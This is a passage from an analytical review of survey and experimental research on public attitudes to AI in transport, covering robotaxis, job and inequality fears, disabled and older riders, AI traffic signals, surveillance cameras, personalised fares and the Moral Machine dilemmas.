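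These gaps are larger than chance would normally produce, but riding experience can explain only part of them. About 5% of Americans said in early 2026 that they had ridden in a driverless car. Even if all of them trusted robotaxis only because they had ridden in one, that would account for at most 5 points. Seeing the cars on the street or hearing about them from friends could affect more people, either raising or lowering their trust. Exposure also doesn't explain why Americans in the ISSP results were less comfortable than people in Japan and South Korea, where robotaxis were much rarer.

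Attachment to driving is another common explanation. Kennedys links British doubts to an attachment to the status quo and reports that 36% of Britons expected a fully functioning network of autonomous vehicles by 2039, compared with about three-quarters of people in China. It notes that expectations were higher where car ownership has a shorter history. Comfort did not follow the same pattern, since residents of Hong Kong, where few households own a car, were the least comfortable of the six groups with driverless cars, taxis and buses.

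In Germany, 54% were not looking forward to buying an autonomous vehicle. YouGov also suggests that this may reflect the importance of the car industry and German scepticism about innovations such as electric cars. However, Japan and South Korea also have large car industries, and their people were among the more comfortable in the ISSP survey, so a large car industry doesn't necessarily make people insist on driving themselves.

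Trust in institutions is a plausible explanation because few passengers can inspect the software. Someone who trusts the regulator may accept its approval, while someone who doesn't may need to see years of safe driving. Trust might help explain why 55% of respondents in China were comfortable with driverless taxis, compared with only 15% in Hong Kong, but so might differences in who answered. The 17-country acceptance model can't test this explanation because it includes no measure of trust in government.

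The ISSP module has about 42,000 respondents but only 29 national averages with which to test explanations for differences between countries. With 29 countries, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.37 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with YouGov's eight it must be stronger than about 0.71. Income, age, trust and internet use also tend to vary together between countries, so several explanations may fit the same ranking.

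Researchers could test this better by asking the same people about driverless cars and about their trust in regulators, then adding trust to the multilevel model. Bautista and colleagues used a model with no explanatory variables, which measures how much countries differ but can't explain why. If adding trust reduced the between-country variance from 0.21 to 0.10, differences in trust could account for about half of it. Researchers would still need to rule out other traits that vary with trust. The result would also apply only to riding in a driverless car, not to camera surveillance or the moral choices a car should make in a crash.

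## Surveys on who gains and who loses

Much of the disagreement within countries is about who will gain from driverless vehicles and who will lose. Most Americans expect driverless cars to help older and disabled people and to put drivers out of work, yet most don't want to ride in one. Blind people are much keener on the technology than sighted people, but other disabled people seem to value it about as much as everyone else.

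### Three questions about fairness

Surveys about fairness cover three separate questions: who would gain access to transport, who would pay or lose work, and whether respondents expect to benefit themselves. A taxi driver might believe that driverless cars would give his blind sister more freedom, put him out of work and be of no use to him. The table shows answers from a November 2021 survey of US adults, published in Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*.

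| Question | Statement about driverless cars | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains access? | Older and disabled people could live more independently | 72% |
| Who pays or loses work? | Many people who drive or deliver for a living would lose their jobs | 83% |
| | The gap between higher- and lower-income Americans would grow | 46% |
| Would I benefit? | I would want to ride in one | 37% |

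Wanting to ride is only a rough measure of personal benefit, since someone who would never get into a driverless car might still expect safer streets. The statement about independence leaves out price, so a respondent could agree that the cars would let blind people travel alone and still doubt that many could afford to use them.

Beliefs about who gains also vary with people's overall opinion of the technology. About half of those who considered driverless cars a good idea for society said older and disabled people would definitely live more independently, compared with 8% of those who considered them a bad idea. Some people may support the cars because of this benefit, while others may already like the cars and so credit them with every benefit they are asked about. The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* reports that respondents to an earlier survey, of 4,135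 adults in 2017, also generally agreed that the cars would help older and disabled people live more independently.

### Lost jobs and the income gap

Behram Wali, an urban planning researcher, analysed the answers of 4,631 people in Pew's 2021 survey. According to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose jobs to driverless cars, and more than 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. About 46% expected the cars to widen the income gap, and 6% expected them to narrow it. Pew's own figures differ by no more than two points, perhaps because of weighting or because Wali analysed fewer people.

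Pew also found that 46% expected no change in the income gap. The public was therefore evenly split on whether driverless cars would increase inequality, although most people expected drivers to lose work. At least 37% of adults (83% minus 46%) must have expected job losses without a wider gap. They may have thought that drivers would find other jobs, or that there are too few drivers to affect the national gap.

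People who expect job losses also do not necessarily object to them, and the measured level of concern depends heavily on the question. YouGov surveyed 1,164 US citizens from its opt-in panel in September 2025 for *Driverless Cars*. Respondents could select any number of disadvantages of driverless taxis, and 60% selected job losses, second only to technical malfunctions at 65%. In the June 2026 London poll, where respondents could choose no more than three concerns, only 25% chose job losses.

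Few people expect lower prices to make up for the lost work. In the US poll, 30% thought driverless cars would have a negative effect on the cost of transportation and 21% a positive one. Only 18% considered lower cost an advantage of a driverless taxi. However, 46% selected not having to tip, which also saves passengers money but takes income from drivers.

KPBS (2026) and other news outlets covered Wali's results in March 2026, more than four years after Pew collected the data. By then Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, was operating in at least ten cities, including Los Angeles, Dallas and Miami, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026). The 2021 respondents were mostly imagining a service that hardly anyone could use, so their answers may not show what people think now that they can see robotaxis competing with human drivers.

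### Willingness to ride and expected inequality

Wali used a joint model, which estimates willingness to ride and expected economic effects together. In simplified form, with two of the outcomes and two of the traits, such a model is

willingness = *a* × education + *b* × awareness + *u*

expected inequality = *c* × education + *d* × awareness + *v*.

Here *u* and *v* are the parts of each answer that the measured traits don't explain. A joint model estimates the correlation between them, which separate regressions would ignore. For example, distrust of technology companies could make people less willing to ride and more likely to expect inequality, even among people with the same education and awareness.

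Suppose 37% of people with the same traits want to ride and 46% expect a wider income gap. If the two views were unrelated, 17% (0.37 × 0.46) would hold both. If *u* and *v* had a correlation of −0.3, about 12.5% would hold both. The correlation would show that the views were connected, but not whether fear of inequality made people less willing to ride.

People with more education, income or awareness of automated vehicles, and those who used the internet more often, tended to be more willing to ride in them. They were also more likely to expect the technology to worsen inequality and disrupt jobs. Lower-income and rural respondents were less willing to ride and also expressed strong concern about the economic effects. These results are compatible because the groups differed only in degree, and about 85% of the sample expected job losses, so the view was probably common in every large group.

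Better-off people may expect more inequality because they have read more about automation, or because they picture people like themselves as the first customers. Alternatively, people who had never thought about the question may have chosen "no change," much as people choose the middle of an agreement scale. If so, better-informed respondents should have been more likely to predict a narrower gap as well as a wider one. Researchers could check this in the Pew data.

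Wali argues that economic fears could hold back adoption, and recommends retraining, stronger social safety nets and programmes to ensure equal access. These policies might be justified for the drivers' sake, but the survey is weaker evidence that they would persuade more people to ride, because the groups most likely to expect inequality were already the most willing to ride. The survey does support Wali's view that raising awareness alone won't remove economic concerns, since the people who knew most about the vehicles were more likely to have those concerns.

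### Gender, age, income and place

Groups could differ because of their values, their exposure to the technology, or the risk they think they would face. The table shows how safe different groups of Americans told YouGov they would feel as passengers in a driverless car.

| Group | Somewhat unsafe | Very unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32% | 27% | 59% |
| Women | 27% | 43% | 70% |
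| Aged 18–29 | 26% | 28% | 54% |
| Aged 65 or over | 31% | 42% | 73% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 37% | 27% | 64% |

Perceived risk probably explains part of the gender gap. In 2021, 46% of men and 27% of women wanted to ride in a driverless car. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) also found more concern about road danger among women. Women may expect more danger than men do from the same car, or they may be less willing to accept the same level of danger. Asking people how safe they would feel can't distinguish between these explanations.

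The age gap also seems to have more to do with safety than with drivers' livelihoods. Pew Research Center's *Older Americans more wary than younger adults about prospect of driverless cars* reports that 83% of people aged 50 or over thought driverless cars would be easy to hack in dangerous ways, compared with 70% of younger adults. Older people were also more likely to expect an increase in traffic deaths and injuries (31% compared with 23%), but the two groups were about equally likely to expect job losses.

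Income made little difference to how many people said they would feel unsafe, but poorer respondents were more likely to choose the stronger answer. Bishop notes that Pew's February 2026 survey also found discomfort across income levels, ages and regions.

Exposure may matter too. In 2021, 54% of people who had heard a lot about driverless cars wanted to ride in one, compared with 32% of those who had heard a little and about 20% of those who had heard nothing. However, people who like the idea of driverless cars are also more likely to read about them.

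Rural Americans have had few chances to encounter robotaxis, which may be one reason for their reluctance. In London, people in the inner boroughs were more supportive than those further out. Politics could also contribute to the rural gap. Rural Americans are more likely to be Republicans, and 42% of Republicans said they would feel very unsafe as passengers, compared with 28% of Democrats. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare rural and urban people with similar politics and similar experience of the vehicles.

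### Fear of crime without a driver

Passengers who trust the software may still fear other passengers. Researchers tested this in an online survey of 2,241 people in India, Pakistan and China between June and October 2022. Respondents were asked to imagine trips shared with strangers on buses and in pooled taxis. The trips varied in length, time of day and security (no supervision, cameras with an emergency button, or a security officer). For each trip, respondents rated how likely a crime was and how likely they were to be a victim, and said whether they would travel.

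| Country and vehicle | Crime likely, with driver | Crime likely, driverless | Unwilling, with driver | Unwilling, driverless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, bus | 33% | 42% | 23% | 39% |
| China, pooled taxi | 27% | 42% | 19% | 35% |
| India, bus | 29% | 62% | 27% | 63% |
| India, pooled taxi | 33% | 66% | 31% | 68% |

The table leaves out Pakistan because the published percentages for trips with and without a driver add up to exactly 100% in all six comparisons. For example, the figures for expecting crime are 70.3% on a driverless bus and 29.7% on a bus with a driver. Separate shares of respondents would be very unlikely to add up this way every time. The percentages may instead show how the people who agreed were divided between the two kinds of trip.

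The Indian results also need caution. The share of respondents unwilling to take a bus rose by 36 percentage points when the bus had no driver, but the researchers' statistical model estimates an effect of only 0.07 standard deviations, which would change the share by 3 points at most. The model accounts for other features of the trip, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

The Chinese results are more consistent. In the model of unwillingness to travel, the coefficient was 0.93 for having no driver, 0.90 for having no security officer, and 0.60 for having no cameras or emergency button. Cameras and an emergency button therefore seem to reassure passengers, though less than a driver or security officer does. Chinese women were considerably more reluctant to travel than Chinese men. In India, one analysis found women more reluctant and another found men more reluctant.

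Respondents expected a higher risk of crime when there was no driver, which may help explain the low comfort with shared rides in the Transportation Heartbeat survey. The samples represent whole populations poorly, though, because the researchers recruited mostly online and, depending on the country, 68% to 81% of respondents were 30 or younger.

Some passengers see the driver as a source of danger. In YouGov's US poll, 30% said that less risk of harm from a human driver was an advantage of driverless taxis, and 26% selected a lower likelihood of discrimination. A woman travelling home at night might therefore prefer to ride alone in a driverless taxi but want a member of staff on a bus.

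### What disabled people want

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025 (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026, *Navigating Toward AI*). Of these, 1,070 had a disability or chronic health condition, 72% had at least a bachelor's degree and 63% were women. Respondents rated how important it was for companies to develop autonomous vehicles and for cities to have good public transport.

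| Group | AV development extremely important | AV development at least somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 22% | 50% |
| Not disabled | 12% | 42% |
| Blind or low vision | 47% | 74% |
| Sighted | 12% | 41% |
| Non-drivers | 37% | 66% |
| Drivers | 11% | 37% |

Among disabled respondents, 50% (535 of 1,070) rated AV development as important, compared with 42% of nondisabled respondents. Blind and low-vision people account for the whole difference. They made up 21% of the sample, or about 364 people, and 74% of them (269) rated it as important. Among the other 706 disabled respondents, about 38% (266) did, slightly below the share of nondisabled respondents.

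This makes sense because 83% of the blind and low-vision respondents didn't drive. A self-driving car removes the main barrier for someone who can't see the road, but not for someone who can't get a wheelchair through the door. The London poll found no significant difference in support between disabled and non-disabled people, although disabled Londoners were more concerned about how the vehicles would handle unexpected situations. If about 200 of the 1,053 respondents were disabled, the poll could have missed a gap in support of up to about 7 percentage points.

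In the American sample, 98% of respondents considered good public transport at least somewhat important, while 47% said the same of AV development. Some of this gap may come from the wording, since few people would object to "good" public transport. Respondents also rated each item separately, so the survey can't show how they would divide a fixed budget. Still, disabled people's interest in AVs doesn't mean they would accept fewer buses, since 92% of them rated public transport as extremely important, compared with 82% of nondisabled people.

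Only 165 respondents had ridden in an AV. Of these, 56% had used a Waymo and 41% a self-driving Tesla, which at the time normally needed a supervising driver. Of the 35 blind and low-vision riders, 49% found the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The blind and low-vision riders described trouble finding the car, on-screen controls they couldn't use, and drop-offs far from their destination. A distant drop-off is harder for blind passengers because they may not know where the car has stopped.

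People with physical disabilities had less experience of AVs. Nine of the 159 had ridden in one, compared with the 16 or so expected if they had ridden at the same rate as everyone else. Heydarian and colleagues attribute this gap to vehicles without ramps, space for mobility aids or ways to secure a wheelchair. The gap is just small enough that it could be due to chance, but one wheelchair user's account supports their explanation. This person had tried a vehicle with a ramp and warned that the ramp would be dangerously steep unless the car stopped beside a kerb, so street design could determine whether an accessible vehicle is usable.

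Price would also limit the benefit. Among disabled riders, 36% said they could afford an AV whenever they needed one, 42% said they could afford one every so often, and 22% said they could not afford one again. The figures for nondisabled riders were similar, at 38%, 49% and 14%. Disabled Americans as a whole have lower incomes and employment rates than this sample, so a smaller share of them could probably afford regular rides.

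About 52% of respondents thought AI would make it easier to get around on foot or by public transport, 12% thought it would not and 36% were unsure. Blind and low-vision people were again more hopeful than sighted people, by 68% to 48%. Many respondents imagined better trip planning, signal timing and hazard warnings, but scepticism was the most common theme in the comments. Respondents wanted accurate information and clear responsibility when a system failed. One person would welcome a warning about a kerb but "would not trust it for crossing a street."

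### Older people and the promise of independence

Many older Americans expect driverless cars to help older and disabled people but don't want to ride in one. In the 2021 survey, 67% of people aged 50 or over thought the cars would help those groups live more independently, compared with 77% of adults under 50. Among the older group, 74% would not want to ride in one, so at least 41% must have held both views.

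The promised benefit may still be real. Most people in their fifties and sixties can drive, and they may have been thinking of someone frailer than themselves. Safety fears could also outweigh a benefit they believe in. Heydarian and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which older adults said they might be more willing to try the vehicles if these had a proven safety record and let passengers override the system.

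The American Foundation for the Blind survey found the opposite age pattern. AV development was at least somewhat important to 57% of respondents aged 66 or over, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 25, and older respondents still rated it as more important after the researchers accounted for whether people drove. The questions in the two surveys differed, and a person can want companies to develop a vehicle without being ready to ride in it. The Foundation's older respondents may also have been more likely to be blind than other Americans their age.

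The Foundation interviewed 181 former drivers, but only once, and it published their answers combined with those of people who had rarely or never driven. A survey that followed people as they gave up driving would better test whether they come to value driverless cars once they need them.

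## Attitudes to AI in traffic management, enforcement and pricing

Travellers have little choice about some uses of AI, such as traffic signals, roadside cameras and fare-setting software. Researchers have rarely asked the public about these uses, and many of the figures come from a single survey question or from an organisation with an interest in the answer. Most people welcome AI-timed signals when given a description of them, while support for cameras depends heavily on what the authorities do with the images.

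### How these systems work

Adaptive signals set which lights turn green, and for how long, based on the positions and speeds of road users. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (2026) describes a Californian controller that tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians in three dimensions. Its signal timing affects everyone at the junction, including people on side roads who may wait longer so that traffic on the main road can keep moving.

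Enforcement cameras photograph passing drivers, and software picks out possible offences. Sussex Police's *New AI cameras to detect traffic offences* (2026) describes cameras in England used to detect drivers using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, a study of a Chinese city, distinguishes conventional cameras from advanced ones that record video constantly and use machine learning to detect various violations. Constant recording captures law-abiding drivers as well as offenders.

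Monitoring systems identify vehicles or people. A number-plate reader records where and when each vehicle passed, and police can search the records later. Facial recognition software in a station compares travellers' faces with a watchlist, and a false match can lead staff to stop an innocent person.

Navigation apps combine location data from many phones to recommend routes. These routes affect both the drivers who follow them and the people who live along them.

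Ride-hailing companies use software to set fares based on the trip, the time and current demand. Surge pricing raises fares for everyone in an area when demand exceeds supply. A personalised fare also depends on data about the customer, so two people could pay different amounts for the same ride.

### AI-timed signals: approval or unfamiliarity?

In the spring 2025 wave of the UK government's Technology Tracker, Copp and colleagues described five uses of AI to a probability sample of 4,058 people.

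| Use, shortened | Support |
|---|---|
| Spotting dangerous items in luggage | 71% |
| Improving journeys with real-time data, such as by retiming traffic lights | 70% |
| Checking bridges, tracks and roads for wear | 64% |
| Helping to manage air traffic | 61% |
| Tracking drivers' faces and eyes for drowsiness, distraction or impairment | 51% |

At least 14% of respondents neither supported nor opposed each use, so at most 16% opposed AI-timed traffic lights. Opposition might be this low because people approve of them or because they have never thought about them.

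Only half of respondents said they knew even a little about AI in transport, and 18% had never heard of it. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 93% of people in a separate UK survey had heard of driverless cars. When Copp and colleagues asked respondents to name advantages of AI in transport without offering a list, 46% did not know of any and 21% said there were none. Since 70% supported the use of AI for traffic lights, at least 37% (46% + 21% + 70% − 100%) must have supported that use without naming any advantage of AI in transport.

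Those respondents probably based their answer on the description, which said that AI could "help traffic move better and reduce congestion" and mentioned no drawbacks. The 70% is therefore good evidence that people want the promised result, but weaker evidence that they would accept the cameras and sensors needed to achieve it, or longer waits for pedestrians.

However, unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the support, because people who knew more about AI in transport were more supportive of all five uses. For luggage scanning, support was 77% among people who claimed some knowledge and 68% among those who had never heard of AI in transport. Knowledge may not have caused the difference, since men and people with higher incomes were more knowledgeable and also more supportive of most uses.

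Questions that mention a cost test approval better. Government Technology's *Poll Finds San Francisco Bay Area Residents Support Smart Traffic Lights* reports that 69% of Bay Area voters polled in 2018 supported traffic lights that respond to actual conditions, even if the money had to come from other transport improvements. In a 2025 telephone survey of 1,004 people in Germany, 63% wanted a new infrastructure fund to prioritise digital traffic control such as smart lights, almost as many as chose motorways (64%), though respondents could choose several priorities. Bitkom's *Große Mehrheit wünscht sich KI-Hilfe bei der Parkplatzsuche* (2025) reports that 88% of Germans welcomed smart lights in 2024, and its *Digital Mobility* (2025) reports that at least 79% welcomed lights linked to AI a year later. Bitkom represents the digital industry, so it has an interest in the results.

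The 2024 survey is also one of the few sources on route guidance. In it, 61% of Germans said they would like AI to plan the best route to their destination. The published results do not cover how people feel about sharing their location or about apps that send traffic through residential streets.

### The MITRE-Harris poll

An earlier US poll used a more balanced description and found less enthusiasm. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned an online survey of 2,096 adults in October 2023. Of these, 44% expected AI and automation to benefit their transport experience over the next ten years, 29% expected harm and 27% expected no impact. Few held strong views; 10% chose "very beneficial" and 11% chose "very detrimental."

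MITRE told respondents that AI could ease congestion, make travel safer and offer driverless rides, but also mentioned doubts about its reliability and security. That warning may partly explain why the favourable share was well below the UK's 70%. The two figures also measure different things. MITRE's question gave autonomous vehicles and smart rail signalling as examples of one category, so someone who welcomed better signals but feared driverless cars had to give one answer for both.

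### An experiment on traffic cameras

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, tested how adding AI to traffic cameras changes people's opinion of them. Online respondents in China, Europe and the United States read descriptions of three systems:

- **Conventional surveillance:** Human operators watch the footage and report accidents.
- **AI-enhanced surveillance:** Software detects accidents and traffic violations and identifies information about the vehicles and pedestrians involved. Security officers then act on it.
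- **AI-enhanced surveillance with public shaming:** The system also recognises offenders' faces and shows their photos, names and ID details on roadside screens.

The study used a 3 × 3 design, with three systems and three regions. Each person rated all three systems, in an order that varied between respondents, but belonged to only one region. The researchers controlled which descriptions people read, so they can attribute differences between a person's three ratings to the descriptions. They could not assign people to regions, so regional differences may reflect who took part, how people use the scale or how freely they criticise state surveillance, as well as real differences in opinion.

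Wang and colleagues analysed 601 of 720 responses, excluding those that were unfinished, came from people in other regions or took less than two and a half minutes. Respondents rated four statements for each of four measures, on a scale from 1 to 7. Capability covered safety, traffic conditions and reliability. Risk meant the chance of being disadvantaged by errors, leaks or misuse of data. Transparency meant knowing what the system collects, why, and who is responsible. Acceptance included statements such as "I like this system." The table shows average scores, adjusted for age and gender.

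| Measure | System | China | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Conventional | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| | AI-enhanced | 5.03 | 4.18 | 4.08 |
| | AI with shaming | 4.89 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Risk | Conventional | 4.21 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| | AI-enhanced | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
| | AI with shaming | 4.46 | 5.44 | 5.37 |
| Transparency | Conventional | 5.02 | 4.91 | 4.89 |
| | AI-enhanced | 5.07 | 4.25 | 4.26 |
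| | AI with shaming | 5.05 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Acceptance | Conventional | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| | AI-enhanced | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| | AI with shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Public shaming was the least accepted system in all three regions. Europeans and Americans clearly preferred conventional surveillance to the AI-enhanced kind, while Chinese respondents rated the two almost equally. Acceptance of conventional surveillance was nearly the same across regions, so a tendency among Chinese respondents to give high scores can't easily explain their higher acceptance of the AI systems.

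Chinese respondents rated AI-enhanced surveillance 1.04 points higher than Europeans did. Wang and colleagues report this gap as 1.04 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. They appear to have divided the gap by the residual variation within each person's ratings, about 1 point. Their test statistics imply that ratings of a single system had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between people in the same region. Dividing by that figure instead gives a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would rate the system above a randomly chosen European about 69% of the time.

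Europeans and Americans thought AI made the cameras both riskier and less capable, so they saw no benefit to offset the risk. The capability scores are surprising because supporters of AI surveillance usually say it improves safety but reduces privacy. Respondents may have doubted the software's accuracy, or their dislike of the system may have lowered all their ratings.

The first two descriptions differed in more than the use of AI. The conventional operators only looked for accidents, while the AI system also caught rule-breakers and identified people. Some of the drop in acceptance may therefore reflect dislike of enforcement or identification, whoever carries it out. Adding a system in which human operators identify offenders would separate this dislike from reactions to AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with public shaming, which combined facial recognition, disclosure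 of personal details and public display.

None of the descriptions gave an error rate, although mistakes matter more when a system publishes names. The Register's *AI snaps business titan jaywalking* (2018) describes a Chinese system that publicly shamed the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking after a camera detected her picture on the side of a bus.

### Number plates, phones and faces

Opinion on police number-plate readers depends on what they are used for. In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a survey of 1,435 US adults, 54% opposed police use of the cameras in their community and 35% supported it. But 88% accepted their use to find missing or abducted children, compared with 18% for monitoring protests. The survey used an opt-in sample, so the contrast between purposes is more reliable than the overall level of opposition.

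Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* reports that 45% of respondents would continue existing programmes with new restrictions and 16% would keep them unchanged. At least 15% must therefore have opposed the cameras but still preferred to keep existing programmes. Some of them may have objected mainly to the current rules.

The institute concludes that safeguards change people's views but messaging does not. One-sided arguments shifted policy preferences by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while 58% of respondents said their support would increase if police adopted the safeguards they had chosen, such as independent audits. This comparison is biased against messaging because the first figure measures a change in answers, while the second is respondents' prediction of their own reaction. A fairer test would describe the cameras with audits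 to one random group and without audits to another, then compare support.

A poll by the camera manufacturer Hanwha Vision America gives a very different impression. 98.3 FM The Word's *Public aid or public worry* reports that 78% of respondents supported number-plate readers, but this includes the 35% who did so only with strict oversight. Including these conditional supporters may explain much of the gap between the two polls.

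No independent survey appears to cover public attitudes to AI cameras that detect speeding or phone use. Gamble (2026) reports that 81% of Britons want phone-detection cameras across the UK, but the figure comes from an insurance comparison website.

Evidence on facial recognition in transport is just as scarce. Biały and colleagues summarise a 2019 survey on facial recognition in general, in which 67% of respondents in China accepted the technology, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in the UK and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people who expected it to improve security were more likely to accept it. The results can't show whether travellers would accept it at a ticket barrier, where the main benefit might be a shorter queue.

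Younger people are keener on driverless cars than older people but seem warier of these other uses of AI. Among Americans, 68% of those aged 25 to 34 opposed number-plate readers, compared with 41% of those aged 65 or over. In the UK, people aged 16 to 29 were more likely than those aged 50 or over to oppose most of the uses that Copp and colleagues described, although few did so. MITRE found that 40% of Generation Z, the youngest adults in its poll, expected AI and automation to harm their transport experience, compared with 27% of other adults. Generation Z was nevertheless the most likely to expect to use driverless vehicles.

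### Fares set by algorithm

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked volunteers to check Uber and Lyft prices for the same trips at almost the same time. They found at least two different prices on each of the 30 routes, and on one route in Kansas City, 55 people received 29 different prices. Consumer Reports reported a median gap of 42% between the lowest and highest price groups, although its press release gives about 50%.

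Surge pricing is unlikely to explain such large differences between near-simultaneous quotes, but the test does not show that the companies used personal data to set the prices. Uber and Lyft deny personalising base fares and say they use personal data only for discounts and promotions. Researchers could investigate further by requesting the same ride from accounts that differ in only one trait, such as how often the customer has travelled.

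Consumer Reports also surveyed 2,183 US adults, most of whom thought drivers should keep most or all of the fare. It estimates that the companies keep 43% to 49.5%. The published survey results cover fairness to drivers but not passengers' views of surge or personalised fares.

The closest evidence on personalised prices comes from campaign groups and covers goods and services in general. The Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters considered it unfair for companies to use personal data to set prices. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (2026) reports that participants knew little about the practice but objected as soon as they heard a brief explanation.

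People in the UK also knew little about AI in transport, but most supported using it to retime traffic lights after reading a short description. People who know little about a use of AI can therefore come to support or oppose it, and their response may depend largely on whether the description stresses a benefit or a harm. The campaigners might have found less one-sided opinions if they had also described a personalised fare that gave poorer passengers a discount.

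### Privacy and its price

People consider privacy important when researchers raise it. In MITRE's poll, 79% said it was important to improve privacy and trust in how transport data is used, compared with 72% for shorter travel times and 67% for equity between regions. The shares who called these "very important" were 39%, 28% and 24%. People are less likely to think of privacy when they have no list to choose from. UK respondents most often mentioned errors (15%), effects on people such as job losses and higher prices (14%), and lack of human oversight (6%) as disadvantages of AI in transport.

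The results for driver monitoring suggest that privacy concerns can reduce support even for uses that improve safety. Tracking drivers' faces and eyes received 19 points less support than retiming traffic lights, and 20% of respondents opposed it. Drivers may also have feared false alarms or resented being supervised in their own cars. Luggage scanning involves inspection too, but it received the most support of the five uses, perhaps because travellers already know it from airports.

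Safeguards could make the trade-off easier to accept. In the US number-plate survey, 53% said police should keep data unconnected to a crime for no more than 30 days, and another 21% said police should not collect it at all. In the UK, 72% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Most respondents to the University of Texas at Austin's Transportation Heartbeat survey wanted communities to have a say in transport AI.

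None of these surveys measures how much privacy people would give up for a faster or safer trip, because respondents could ask for both. A choice experiment could measure this by having people choose between, for example, signals that save them two minutes a day but store number plates for a month, and signals that save one minute and store nothing. Researchers could vary the minutes saved, the storage period and who can see the data to estimate how much time people would give up for privacy. They could also vary how long pedestrians wait, to test whether drivers would accept a slower journey to make the signals fairer.

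## Experiments on moral choice, safety standards and persuasion

A poll can show that people who worry about crashes are more likely to oppose driverless cars, but not whether the worry causes the opposition. An experiment can test that. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, change one thing that one group reads or sees, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the change.

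The margin of error for a difference between two groups is wider than for one percentage. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of two groups give a certain answer, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √( *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂ ).

With 500 people in each group and both shares near 50%, this is 6.2 percentage points.

Random assignment guards against bias only in the comparisons that researchers randomise. Some of the best-known results on driverless cars come from asking the same people two questions in a row, which lets participants see what the researchers are comparing.

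### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online studies with a total of 1,928 Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked participants about situations like one in which a driverless car is about to hit ten pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. They call a car "utilitarian" if its software minimises deaths, even if that means killing the passenger.

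| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, imagining a family member on board? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a self-protective car, 19 for a utilitarian one |
| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
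| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a regulation? | Median of 59 without it, 21 with it |

The remaining study, with 451 participants, varied the number of pedestrians at risk. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

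Bonnefon and colleagues describe the pattern as a social dilemma. Everyone is safer on average if all cars minimise deaths, but each owner is safer still in a car that puts its own passengers first. Governments often solve such problems by law, for example by requiring vaccination before children start school. Participants disliked that solution, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it could lead to more deaths than it prevents by discouraging people from buying the cars.

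In a hypothetical case, driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year once they were common, and a utilitarian rule would prevent another 50 a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, 10,000 more people would die, and the rule would take 200 years to prevent as many deaths.

This argument depends on the drop from 59 to 21 in willingness to buy, but that comparison was not randomised. Each participant rated the car both with and without the regulation, after imagining a crash in which the car could sacrifice them, and in some versions their child as well. Few people would prefer the regulated car when the two are presented side by side. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of participants that all cars follow the rule, tell the rest nothing about it, and ask everyone the same question about buying. Asking about buying also suits private cars better than robotaxis, whose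 passengers don't choose the software. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied a much wider range of dilemmas. On a website launched in June 2016, they showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes, each of which killed one group of characters and spared another. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

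Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software also randomised three other factors, for a total of nine: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

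Because the software varied the factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one averaged over all the others. The effect of age is

P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old) = 0.49.

In a dilemma between a young group and an old one, these two probabilities add up to 1. The young group's chance of survival is therefore (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2, or about 75%.

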